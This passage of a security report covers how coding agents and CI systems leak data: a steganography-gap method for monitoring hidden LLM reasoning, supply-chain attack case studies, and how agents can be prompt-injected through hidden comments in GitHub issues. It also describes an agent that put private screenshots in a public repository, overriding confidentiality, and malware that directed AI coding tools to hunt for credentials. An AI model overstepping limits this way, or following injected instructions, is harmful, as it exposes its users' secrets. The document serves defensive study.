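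The main practical objection to these definitions is that they require the warden to know what normal output looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about the written reasoning of language models in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. (Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another.) To collect examples of normal reasoning, researchers would first have to know which examples contain hidden messages, which is what they are trying to find out. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not represent another.

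The objection also applies to code. A company would need many commits that it knew to be clean, from the same model and for similar tasks, and a model update could make them outdated. Commits from human developers wouldn't be a good substitute, because an agent may write differently for harmless reasons. Anwar and colleagues note that searching for suspicious-looking text can raise false alarms and miss hidden messages, since strange wording may be a side effect of training and a hidden message may look entirely normal.

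### Measuring hidden information by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues propose testing for hidden information by measuring what a message enables someone to do. An investigator, called the Auditor, gives two readers of similar ability the same task, with and without the message, and scores their answers. One reader, the Receiver, knows how to decode any hidden content, while the other, the Sentinel, is trusted by the Auditor and does not. If the message helps the Receiver more than the Sentinel, that is evidence of hidden information.

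For either reader, the usable information in a message is

*I* = best expected score with the message − best expected score without it

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*(Receiver) − *I*(Sentinel).

In an invented example, the Auditor asks both readers to name the database password. Neither can do so without the commit. After seeing it, the Receiver succeeds in 90% of trials and the Sentinel in none, so the gap is 90 percentage points. The normalized score is the gap divided by the Receiver's gain. Here it is 1, which means all the useful information was available only to the Receiver. If the Sentinel had succeeded in 45% of trials, the score would be 0.5.

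This requires no sample of normal output. It can also reveal a message that is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition, because it tests what the Receiver does as well as what the text looks like. In controlled experiments on language models' reasoning, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's ability. They also used the gap to detect and reduce hidden reasoning.

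The method depends on having a suitable Receiver. It is reasonable to assume one is available for hidden reasoning, where the model writes for its own later use and researchers can run the same model again. But the person who can decode a stolen password may be an unknown outsider. If the Auditor's Receiver doesn't know the encoding scheme, it does no better than the Sentinel, so the gap is zero even though the password has leaked.

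The Auditor also has to choose the right task. A test for the database password won't reveal a hidden customer list. The company can test for the secrets it knows the agent had, but a coding agent may have read thousands of files, and almost any of them could contain something private.

The only relevant difference between the two readers must be that the Receiver knows the scheme. If the Receiver is better at understanding the agent's style of code, the gap will be positive even when nothing is hidden. If the Sentinel works out the scheme, the gap will shrink or disappear, although the company's human reviewers might still miss the message. The formula uses the best possible score for each class of reader, but an experiment can measure only the readers it has, so poor performance by either one can distort the result.

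A commit with a zero gap can still be unsafe to publish. A password in plain text helps both readers equally, so the gap is zero even though the commit exposes the entire secret. A company would still need an ordinary credential scan. The measure looks more useful for investigating an incident than for approving every commit. If investigators recover the instructions that told an agent how to hide data, they can build a Receiver and test which earlier commits contain hidden data.

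## How have supply-chain attacks moved data out through code and build systems?

Attackers who have stolen data from development systems on a large scale have sent secrets out through ordinary network connections, build logs and public repositories. They have rarely needed a hidden channel. Most used supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker alters software or a service that other organizations rely on, so that the victims' computers run the attacker's code.

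### Codecov's upload script (2021)

Codecov reports how much of a program's code its tests run. In 2021, a customer's CI server could send Codecov the results by downloading a script called the Bash Uploader and running it after the tests. Someone altered that script on January 31, according to *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Codecov discovered the change on April 1, corrected the script immediately and notified customers two weeks later.

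According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), for those 60 days the script also copied the CI server's environment variables and the address of the customer's repository, and sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Many companies keep build credentials in environment variables, as the company in the running example does with its database password. The customers' repositories hadn't changed, so reviewing their commits would not have revealed the theft.

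The Codecov attack began with a credential in a build artifact. Security Affairs' *Codecov was a victim of a supply chain attack* quotes Codecov's explanation that an error in how it created a Docker image, a ready-to-run package of software, let the attacker extract the credential needed to modify the script.

Codecov's customers included Atlassian, GoDaddy and the Washington Post, but a customer lost secrets only if its servers ran the altered script where the script could read them. That April, Reuters reported, citing investigators, that the attackers had used stolen credentials to get into hundreds of customers' networks. The software company HashiCorp replaced the key it used to sign its releases after finding that the attack had exposed it.

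Codecov later wrote that a customer reported the problem after checking the script by the method in Codecov's documentation. The check compares a fingerprint calculated from the downloaded file with one that Codecov publishes, and any customer could have run it at any time in the previous two months. Codecov then revised its procedures for generating and replacing keys and for signing and distributing software. On April 29 it gave customers a partial list of the environment variables that the attacker had probably taken.

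### Dependency confusion (2021)

In February 2021, while the altered Codecov script was still in use, security researcher Alex Birsan's *Dependency Confusion* (2021) described a way to get into companies' build systems without first breaking into anything. Birsan got the idea from the dependency list of a public PayPal project. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), some packages on the list weren't on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, because PayPal had written them for its own use and kept them on an internal registry. Birsan wondered which package a computer would install if someone published another with the same name on npm.

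At many companies, when a public package had the same name as a private one, the package manager installed the public one. Some package managers checked both registries and took the package with the highest version number, which an outsider could set as high as they liked.

Systems at more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Uber, Tesla, Yelp and Shopify, automatically fetched Birsan's packages, according to Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies*. The packages sent back only enough information to identify each machine they reached. They used DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address, because Birsan expected corporate networks to block more obvious connections. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) treats the work as a test, not a real attack. The companies paid over $130,000 in bug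 bounties for it, according to Willison's *10th February 2021* (2021).

PayPal's public dependency list disclosed the names of a few internal packages, which were all an outsider needed to choose which package names to publish under. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the list, since every name was correct. A coding agent makes the same kind of disclosure when it adds an internal package to a public project's dependency list.

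The remedy was mostly to change settings. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that version 2 of Composer, the package manager for the PHP programming language, stops looking by default once it finds a package in the company's own repository. Companies can also register their internal package names publicly so that nobody else can take them. An offline agent can't trigger the wrong download itself, but the CI server that builds its branch can, so that server needs the safer settings too.

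### XZ Utils (2024)

XZ Utils is compression software that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust released two versions containing a backdoor, meant to give hidden access to the computers that installed them. The backdoor is not known to have carried any data out, but it is relevant here because of where the attacker put its parts.

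Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that the attacker had committed to the public repository as test data. A compression project needs such files, including some that are deliberately damaged, and a reviewer can't read them as text. The rest was a build script that extracted the hidden code and put it into the finished program. The attacker included this script only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download and build. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out that anyone who downloaded the release would get the compromised code, even though nothing in the repository would look amiss.

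Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the XZ backdoor because remote logins to his test machines were using too much processor time. He disclosed it on March 29, 2024, in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he wrote that he had noticed odd symptoms over several weeks. He first suspected that someone had compromised the package made by Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, and then discovered that the problem came from the XZ project itself.

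The first bad version was then about a month old and the second just under three weeks old, which limited the damage. Linux Compatible noted that most of the affected distributions were very new or "rolling" releases, which receive updates continuously. Distributions returned to earlier versions. GitHub disabled the XZ repository, which broke the links in Freund's message to the evidence. In *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, Patrakov (2024) had to direct readers to a surviving copy.

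For a company that uses coding agents, XZ shows that approving a commit doesn't guarantee what is in the package built from it. The company can address this by building its releases from the reviewed repository on a machine it controls, without adding any files. It can also check whether any test uses the binary test files. Freund noticed that no test in the first bad version used the two files.

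### tj-actions and the build log (March 2025)

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs automated jobs called workflows, which a project defines in files in its repository. A workflow can call ready-made steps, called actions, that other people maintain. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a commit or pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it.

In March 2025, an attacker changed the code of the GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files and moved its existing version labels to the malicious version, so projects that had asked for an older release received the new code without changing anything. The altered action printed the CI server's secrets in the build log. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for CI systems, discovered the change on March 14. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*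 reports that StepSecurity found no evidence that the action had sent the secrets to any remote destination.

The data left through the log itself. A public repository's logs are often public too, and an outsider can read public logs in a browser, so the attacker needed no server to receive the data. Blocking the CI server's connections to unknown addresses would not have helped, because the CI service displays the log with its normal results. The altered test in the running example would leak secrets in the same way.

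Vumetric's *GitHub Action supply chain attack exposed secrets in 218 repos* (2025) reports an estimate that 218 repositories leaked secrets, about 1% of the 23,000 that used the action. The security company Endor Labs made the estimate by examining 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. It found that 614 had run the action during the attack, and it found secrets in the logs of 218. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* explains that some of the other runs took place before the attacker had moved all the version labels. The estimate covers public repositories, whose logs researchers could read.

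The exposed secrets were mainly GitHub access tokens that expire within 24 hours, although some repositories also exposed longer-lasting credentials for Amazon's cloud and for npm. GitGuardian, which makes secret-scanning tools, tested the leaked secrets and could confirm only 1% as valid. It took this, and the number of logs that owners had already cleared, as signs of a quick response. It also argued that logs were a poor way to extract secrets, because the attacker probably couldn't collect the short-lived ones in time to use them. GitGuardian suggested that the attacker may have wanted one particular repository, which fits later news coverage that named the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as the initial target.

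Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to November 2024, when the attackers began moving through the repositories of SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors. They used credentials stolen from one project to get into the next, reaching reviewdog, a code review project, and then tj-actions. The count of 218 repositories covers only this last and most visible stage. According to CISA (2025), the reviewdog compromise that companies needed to check for lasted less than two hours on March 11.

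CISA urged companies to find every workflow that had used the action and every secret it might have exposed. A project can protect itself against moved labels by naming the exact commit of the action it wants, because an attacker who controls the action can't change the contents of an existing commit.

### The Nx attack and the victims' AI tools (August 2025)

Nx is a tool for building software, with about 6 million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where the versions stayed for four hours. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, the attackers started with a pull request. An automated check of its title mistakenly ran part of the text as commands, on a server that had permission to change the repository. The attackers used that access to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages.

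This was possible partly because the Nx repository still had an old GitHub default that let every workflow write to it. GitHub made workflow permissions read-only by default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones. A company that adds a coding agent to an older repository could still have the old setting without knowing it.

When a developer installed one of the malicious packages, a script searched the computer for credentials and other sensitive files. It then used GitHub's command-line program to upload what it found to a new public repository in the developer's own GitHub account. Many developers stay logged in to that program, so the script didn't have to steal a password first.

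The script also looked for installed AI coding tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and gave them written instructions to search for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* presents this as a development of "living off the land", which means using trusted programs already on a victim's machine. The attack differs from prompt injection through a bug report because a malicious program was already running and started the AI tool itself. The AI tools helped with the search, but GitHub's ordinary program uploaded the data. If a model had refused the instructions, the search would have been less thorough, but the script could still have uploaded whatever it found without help.

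TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 of these public repositories and over 20,000 files. According to a timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, an Nx extension for a popular code editor automatically installed the malicious versions on some victims' machines. On the evening of August 28, attackers began using GitHub tokens from the first theft to make victims' private repositories public. npm had removed the malicious packages by then, but that didn't disable the stolen tokens. Victims who had revoked their tokens in the two days since the first theft were safe from this second wave.

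Community members warned the Nx team. The team could tell that the packages were not its own because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, but npm let people install packages without that record. Nx has since stopped using stored publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release. It also requires approval before CI runs any outside contributor's code.

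In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the GitHub proxy is limited to attached repositories, which should have blocked the upload. A developer's own machine without a sandbox would have had no comparable restriction.

### Shai-Hulud (September and November 2025)

Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading program in MITRE's catalog, sent stolen data out the same way as the Nx attack. It arrived in infected npm packages. If the secrets it stole included an npm publishing token, it added itself to the victim's packages and spread to the people who installed them. The first wave was discovered on September 15, 2025, when a developer noticed suspicious new versions of popular packages.

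The second wave followed on November 24. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that the new version could infect up to 100 packages maintained by a single victim. If it couldn't log in to GitHub or find any tokens, it tried to delete the files in the user's home directory. Defenders therefore had reason to be careful, since blocking the malware's access to GitHub on an infected machine could trigger the deletion.

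Published counts of the damage vary widely, partly because the malware was still spreading when people made them. On September 16, news outlets reported at least 187 affected packages in that month's wave. By September 22, GitHub, which owns npm, had removed more than 500, and the later count is the better guide to the wave's size.

The November counts also measure different things. On the first day, the cloud security company Wiz found more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data under about 350 accounts. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, eventually listed 796 infected packages, a measure of how far the malware had spread. Neither figure gives the number of victims. The repositories averaged about 70 per account, and the malware sometimes published one victim's secrets under another victim's name.

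GitHub responded mainly by making npm credentials less useful to steal. It withdrew npm's older long-lived publishing tokens in December 2025, limited how long the newer ones last, and encouraged projects to publish without stored tokens, as Nx had begun to do.

### Attacks on workflow files (2026)

Several attackers in 2026 wrote directly to the workflow files that tell CI servers what to run. On April 3, a one-day-old GitHub account submitted more than 256 pull requests containing code to steal secrets, according to SafeDep's *prt-scan*. The targets included projects from Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks. Like the tj-actions attacker, this one used no outside server; the secrets left through build logs and pull request comments. Each pull request was an attempt that succeeded only if the project's CI server ran the code with secrets available.

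On May 18, attackers pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits in six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack*. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that moved through hundreds of organizations by using each victim's secrets to reach the next. That spring, the group got a GitHub employee's credentials through a malicious code-editor extension, and GitHub disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to its internal repositories. In October, more than 500 accounts committed credential-stealing workflows to tens of thousands of repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

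The next campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*, began on November 10. The attacker had working credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the attacker opened pull requests and pushed commits as the accounts' real owners would, without exploiting any flaw in GitHub Actions.

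The attacker used a harmless-looking pull request to test whether an account could write to a repository. If it could, the attacker often committed a program that collected the secrets and cloud credentials the CI server could access and looked for access tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In most cases the attacker added the program to an existing workflow, but in 771 repositories it would also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's dependencies.

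The malicious program arrived in a commit and sent the secrets directly to the attacker's servers. The attacker then reversed the change and deleted the run's record and logs, usually within a minute. According to *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026), often the only trace left was a skipped number in the list of workflow runs. Without the logs, owners couldn't see which secrets had leaked, as they could in the tj-actions attack, so they had to assume that every secret the workflow could reach had been stolen.

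The published figures describe successive stages of the attack:

| Count | Counted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 61,764 | Aikido, in a search that ended on November 11 | Repositories that received a test pull request |
| Over 63,000 | StepSecurity, on the morning of November 12 | Test pull requests that GitHub's search returned |
| 8,093 | SafeDep, up to early November 12, as reported by The Hacker News | Public repositories that received malicious commits on their main branch |
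| 1,806 | Aikido, as reported on November 12 by The Hacker News | Repositories in which the program ran |
| 1,835 | Aikido, as reported in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* | The same measure a day later |

The last two rows come closest to a count of thefts. They amount to about 3% of the repositories the attacker tested. All the figures leave out private repositories, so the true totals are probably higher.

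About 90% of the test pull requests were still open on November 12, which suggests that most owners had not noticed or dealt with them. More than 10,000 of the pull requests were in repositories that the hijacked account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or through an organization. A company's exposure therefore depended partly on how well its outside contributors protected their credentials.

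Blocking the attacker's known servers worked for less than two days. StepSecurity found that from about 05:30 UTC on November 12, new copies of the program sent the stolen data only to a Telegram chat. A list of blocked addresses has to be updated whenever the attacker switches to a new one. A CI server that can contact only a short list of approved addresses would have blocked connections to both the original servers and Telegram, as long as Telegram wasn't on the list.

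Systems that automatically release a new package after every change spread the program to one PHP package and two versions of a Go module, which the attacker may not have intended. The Go versions contained it only in a workflow file, which a Go build never runs, but Aikido advised anyone who had installed the PHP package to treat the machine as compromised.

Victims had to replace the stolen secrets, but that did not always lock the attacker out. The program could change settings in a victim's Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts so that the attacker could still log in, and the victim had to find and remove each change. How the attacker obtained most of the GitHub credentials remains unknown. StepSecurity linked 173 of the test pull requests to tokens issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, but found no evidence of a breach of Fly.io's own systems. Accounts affected by GhostAction,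 a campaign in October, were significantly more likely to be hijacked in November, although Aikido thinks different people were probably behind the two campaigns.

### How an agent's commit differs

Most of these attackers ran malicious code on a machine that had secrets and a network connection. The direct connections in the Codecov and November 2026 attacks would fail in an offline agent's sandbox, but they could succeed on a CI server that has internet access and runs the agent's commit.

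The tj-actions attack and the April 2026 campaign are more troubling than the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks for a company that relies on cutting off the network. The first two moved data out through logs and pull request comments, which developers need and which stay available when a company blocks everything else. The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks used public repositories, so they had to create new repositories or change who could see existing ones. A company can deny an agent both of those permissions without interfering with its work, but it can't as easily stop the agent from writing a test that prints something to the logs.

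None of the thieves is known to have hidden stolen data in code that looked normal. The Nx and Shai-Hulud attackers put it in conspicuous repositories that researchers could find with a search. Only the XZ attacker worked hard at concealment, and the aim was to get malicious code in. These cases are very weak evidence of how often concealed leaks happen, because a well-hidden leak might never have become public. The attackers also had easier options, as one would expect from Gligor's argument about open channels. An agent without those options would be in a different position.

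Another difference is that the 2026 attackers needed stolen credentials to push to other people's repositories, while a company deliberately gives its agent permission to push. The difference is smaller than it seems because in both cases the commit comes from an account that is allowed to push, so checking the sender's identity doesn't reveal the problem.

People found several of these attacks through signs that had little to do with the stolen data. The Codecov script didn't match its published checksum, XZ made logins slow, and the Nx packages lacked a record of where they came from. Secret scanning could have found credentials in some of the logs and repositories, and program analysis might have flagged scripts that sent environment variables elsewhere. But when the logs or repositories were public, scanning only after publication would have been too late to prevent the exposure.

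The short lifetime of the secrets most clearly limited the harm. Most of the tokens in the tj-actions logs expired within a day, before the attacker could easily collect them. The company in the running example could take the same precaution by giving the agent a temporary password for a test database with no real customer data. A commit, a log or a comment could still expose the password, but it would soon be useless to whoever found it.

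## How often do coding agents leak data when nobody is attacking?

The published measurements don't give a rate of accidental leaks per task. The closest is a count of about 3.2 secrets per hundred public commits that Claude Code helped write in 2025, roughly twice the average for public GitHub. Other researchers have counted leaked screenshots and settings files, but they don't know how much agent work produced them.

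### Secrets in commits co-authored by Claude Code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

These percentages appear to count secrets per 100 commits rather than the share of commits that contain a secret. Dividing the year's 28.65 million secrets by its 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, and GitGuardian charts its results as secrets per 1,000 commits. A commit with ten secrets would therefore count ten times. If an agent puts more code into each commit than a person does, its rate will be higher even if its code has no more secrets per line.

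GitGuardian calls the first group "co-authored" commits. Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as a co-author, and GitGuardian presumably used that line to identify them. Users can turn the line off, and those commits then count only toward the general average, as does the work of other AI tools. The 1.5% is therefore not a rate for people working without AI. The line also doesn't show who wrote the secret, because a developer may have typed a key into a file that Claude later committed. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and push.

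Project type could explain some of the gap, since people who use Claude Code may be more likely to build software that needs keys for AI services. Leaks of these keys rose 81% in 2025, much faster than leaks of secrets in general. Inexperience could explain some of it too, since agents let people with little training publish software. But 54% of all active developers on public GitHub made their first commit that year, so the general average includes many beginners as well. A fair test would compare commits of similar size in similar projects by similar developers, with and without an agent.

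Both rates are averages for the year, so they can't show whether the gap narrowed as the models improved. The rate for commits made with AI tools also gives more weight to the second half of 2025, when the number of those commits rose steeply. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and benefits when leaks look serious, which is more reason to distrust its emphasis than the ratio between the rates, as long as it searched both groups of commits the same way.

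Some of these secrets probably leak because agents follow setup instructions. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides often include instructions to put a key directly in the configuration file. An agent that follows them correctly will write the key there, and the next commit may include the file.

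### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that developers at over 300 organizations had published more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 GitHub repositories. A search for credentials would have missed this leak. The organizations, which Glow doesn't name, include a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies.

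In the cases that Glow investigated, a developer had made an ordinary request for an agent to change something visible, such as a page layout, and show reviewers how it looked before and after. GitHub's service for adding images to a pull request worked only in a web browser. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but could not attach images. Because agents working in a terminal couldn't use the browser service, some put the images in a new public repository and linked to them from the private pull request.

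Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. The test project was a version of Minesweeper in a private repository, and the task was to change the header's color and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub loads images in a pull request description as an anonymous visitor would, so reviewers would see a broken image if the file was in a private repository. It was also trying to keep everything except the game's one page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to host the screenshots elsewhere and created a public repository for them.

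The agent could reach this conclusion only by ignoring confidentiality. It could have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked the developer to attach them. Glow calls the reasoning representative of many of the affected organizations, but one demonstration shows only that an agent can behave this way, not how often agents given the same request would choose a public repository.

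The consequences varied widely. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent fixed an internal billing screen and published screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial services firm, the images showed an internal payments console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

At one software vendor, the workaround became routine. Agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Saving a method is normally helpful, but here it led the agents to repeat a mistake on every development ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months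 before release.

About a third of the affected organizations had developers who ran gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organizations, the agent had found the tool by itself. Leaks through gitshot are harder to attribute to an agent, because a developer can also choose to run it.

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. Glow recommends starting the search with the list of people who commit to the company's private repositories, including those who have left. It also recommends checking the files attached to releases, since a repository can look empty while its releases contain images.

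The figure of 13,000 images comes from Glow, which sells security products for AI tools. Nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled properly in the same months, so the mishandling could be common or rare. The total is also a minimum, because Glow expects it missed some organizations.

The tool limitation may now be gone. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub's command-line program has gained an option to attach images, but that saved skills may still contain the old method. Companies therefore need to search their agents' instructions as well as update the program. According to Markovic's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), companies can also configure most agents not to work unattended. That helps only if developers read what they approve, and in the test Anthropic published in August,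 most developers did not refuse a clearly dangerous command.

Narrower permissions would have been more reliable. Most of these leaks required the agent to create a repository or write to one unrelated to its task, and the GitHub proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions should block both.

### Passwords in saved approvals

The next leak could happen in an existing repository. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs most commands. According to Anthropic, the tool creates a local settings file in the project the first time a user gives a standing approval, for example by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again". Sometimes the saved approval covers a general pattern, such as all commands that run the tests. In other cases, the file stores the exact command, including any password in it, as plain text.

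In November 2026, the software security company Apiiro reported a search of public GitHub for these files. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Those 1,122 copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud.

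Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token that appeared beside the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. These requirements should have excluded many harmless values, such as passwords for a database on the developer's own machine. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, although one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

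To keep the file out of commits, Claude Code adds it to a list of files Git should ignore when it first writes the file in a Git repository. That list belongs to one user on one computer, so a colleague who copies the project doesn't get it. The list also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, notes that later approvals then go into the tracked file without warning.

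In many cases, Claude Code itself seems to have committed its settings file. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit crediting Claude as co-author had changed the file. Claude Code's commit instructions include a warning about some files that commonly hold credentials, but Cornelißen writes that the warning doesn't cover the settings file.

The 1.1% average combines very different rates for light and heavy use. About one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 under 500 bytes. Each standing approval adds to the file, so the developers who rely on the agent most are the most exposed. The share of all Claude Code users who have leaked a secret this way could be much lower, because the sample included only files that were already public, where the precaution had failed or had never applied.

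Apiiro found another 734 secrets that appeared only in older versions of the local file, usually because someone had deleted the file. It also found secrets in 298 of 76,011 copies of a second settings file, which teams share on purpose, and in transcripts of agent sessions that developers had stored in their repositories. A transcript may expose a password that appears nowhere in the code.

With the history, shared settings and transcripts included, the total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Press reports have mixed up the counts. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), for instance, gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the local settings files, but that is the number of files. InfoQ's figure of 1,160 further secrets is consistent with the total, since current copies contained 1,379. Of those 1,160, 734 came from older versions,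 which leaves about 426 for the shared settings and transcripts together.

At GitGuardian's rate of 3.2 secrets per hundred commits, a million commits would contain 32,000 secrets, more than twelve times as many as Apiiro found in total. Apiiro may have used a stricter definition of a secret, but saved approvals and transcripts probably account for only a small part of what GitGuardian measured.

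The same settings file has also turned up in npm packages. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with noticing it there first. Lakera, an AI security company, then examined about 46,500 packages, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 contained the file. Of those files, 33 held live credentials. That share, about one in 13, is much higher than on GitHub, but it is based on a few hundred files. Git's personal ignore list doesn't keep the file out of npm packages, because npm follows the project's own rules about what to include.

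A better model won't necessarily fix this, because the cause is how the software stores approvals. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code wrote the full command to a project file by default. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded in November that the team was considering a simple secret scan, among other measures, and would build prototypes first, but he gave no date.

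Meanwhile, developers can keep the password out of the command in the running example by having the agent refer to the password's environment variable by name. A standing approval then saves only that name, whereas it saves the password itself if the agent looks it up and writes it into the command. Anyone who finds a secret in one of these files should replace the secret before cleaning up, because deleting the file doesn't undo the leak.

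### The Claude Code source map

A leak involving Anthropic's own product began in the packaging of a release. Before publishing a JavaScript program, developers usually run a tool that compresses the code and makes it hard to read. The tool can also produce a source map, a file that links each part of the compressed program to the original code so that developers can trace errors. Some source maps contain the full original code.

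In March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code on npm with its source map. Anyone who downloaded the package could recover about half a million lines of the program's source code, and copies soon spread on GitHub. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it exposed no customer data or credentials.

A coding agent could cause the same leak with a change that looks reasonable. Suppose a company keeps its source code private but publishes the finished program. A developer asks an agent to make error reports easier to read, and the agent turns on source maps. The commit changes one setting and contains no private data, but the build then copies the private code into the public package. To catch the leak, a reviewer would have to know what the setting does and which files the release process leaves out. It is easier to list the package's contents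 before publishing and stop the release if it contains an unexpected file.

### What accidental leaks imply about deliberate ones

None of these leaks was concealed. Anyone who found the settings files could read the passwords, and the screenshots were not disguised. Nothing suggests that any agent meant to give data to an outsider. In Glow's test, the agent was trying to satisfy its reviewers, and it stated in its explanation that it had created a public repository.

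An agent that wanted to leak data could use the same commits, images and packages, which it would already have permission to produce. Accidental leaks can also go unnoticed for months. In half of the repositories with a secret in a current settings file, the secret had been on the main branch for at least 217 days. A company that can overlook a readable password for that long has little reason to expect that it would notice disguised data.

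These measurements are almost no help in estimating how often agents leak data deliberately. Accidental leaks depend mostly on how careful the agent is and how its tools work, while deliberate leaks depend on what the agent is trying to do. A new model could halve the rate GitGuardian measured without being any less likely to leak on purpose. The counts also don't set an upper limit on deliberate leaks, because GitGuardian and Apiiro looked only for recognizable credentials, and Glow only for images that people could see.

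Accidental leaks also make deliberate ones harder to identify. When a company finds its database password in an agent's commit, carelessness is by far the most likely explanation, because careless leaks are common and nobody has documented a coding agent publishing a password for its own purposes. In the rare case where the leak was deliberate, the company would still have good reason to think it was an accident. The company should replace the password either way, but to find out what happened, it would need the session transcript, stored where the agent can't change it.

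## Can outsiders make a coding agent publish secrets?

Researchers have made coding agents from several vendors publish secrets by writing instructions into issues, pull requests and comments. Real attempts look rare. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million public items on GitHub and found 43 hidden attacks on AI agents, 19 of which tried to steal secrets.

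### Why a bug report can work as an instruction

A language model can't reliably tell instructions from the other material it reads. A bug report is closer to an instruction than most text because it describes what is wrong and what should happen instead, and the agent's job is to act on it. If an outsider adds a request for diagnostic output, it may look like part of the task.

Many projects now run agents that sort new issues, review pull requests or answer comments. These agents often start automatically, and an outsider can then trigger them without persuading anyone at the project to act.

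A person supervising the agent may not see everything it reads. GitHub's text format allows comments that are hidden on the displayed page, but most agents receive the raw text, including these comments. In the running example, the developer could read an ordinary report about the settings page and assign it to an agent, which would also receive a hidden paragraph.

An agent that follows an outsider's instructions on GitHub can publish a secret there using permissions it needs anyway, because review agents have to post comments and coding agents have to push commits. The outsider can then read the secret in a browser. A firewall that blocks unknown destinations doesn't stop this, since all the traffic goes to GitHub. GitHub supplies two parts of the lethal trifecta, the untrusted text and the route out.

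### Comment and Control (April 2026)

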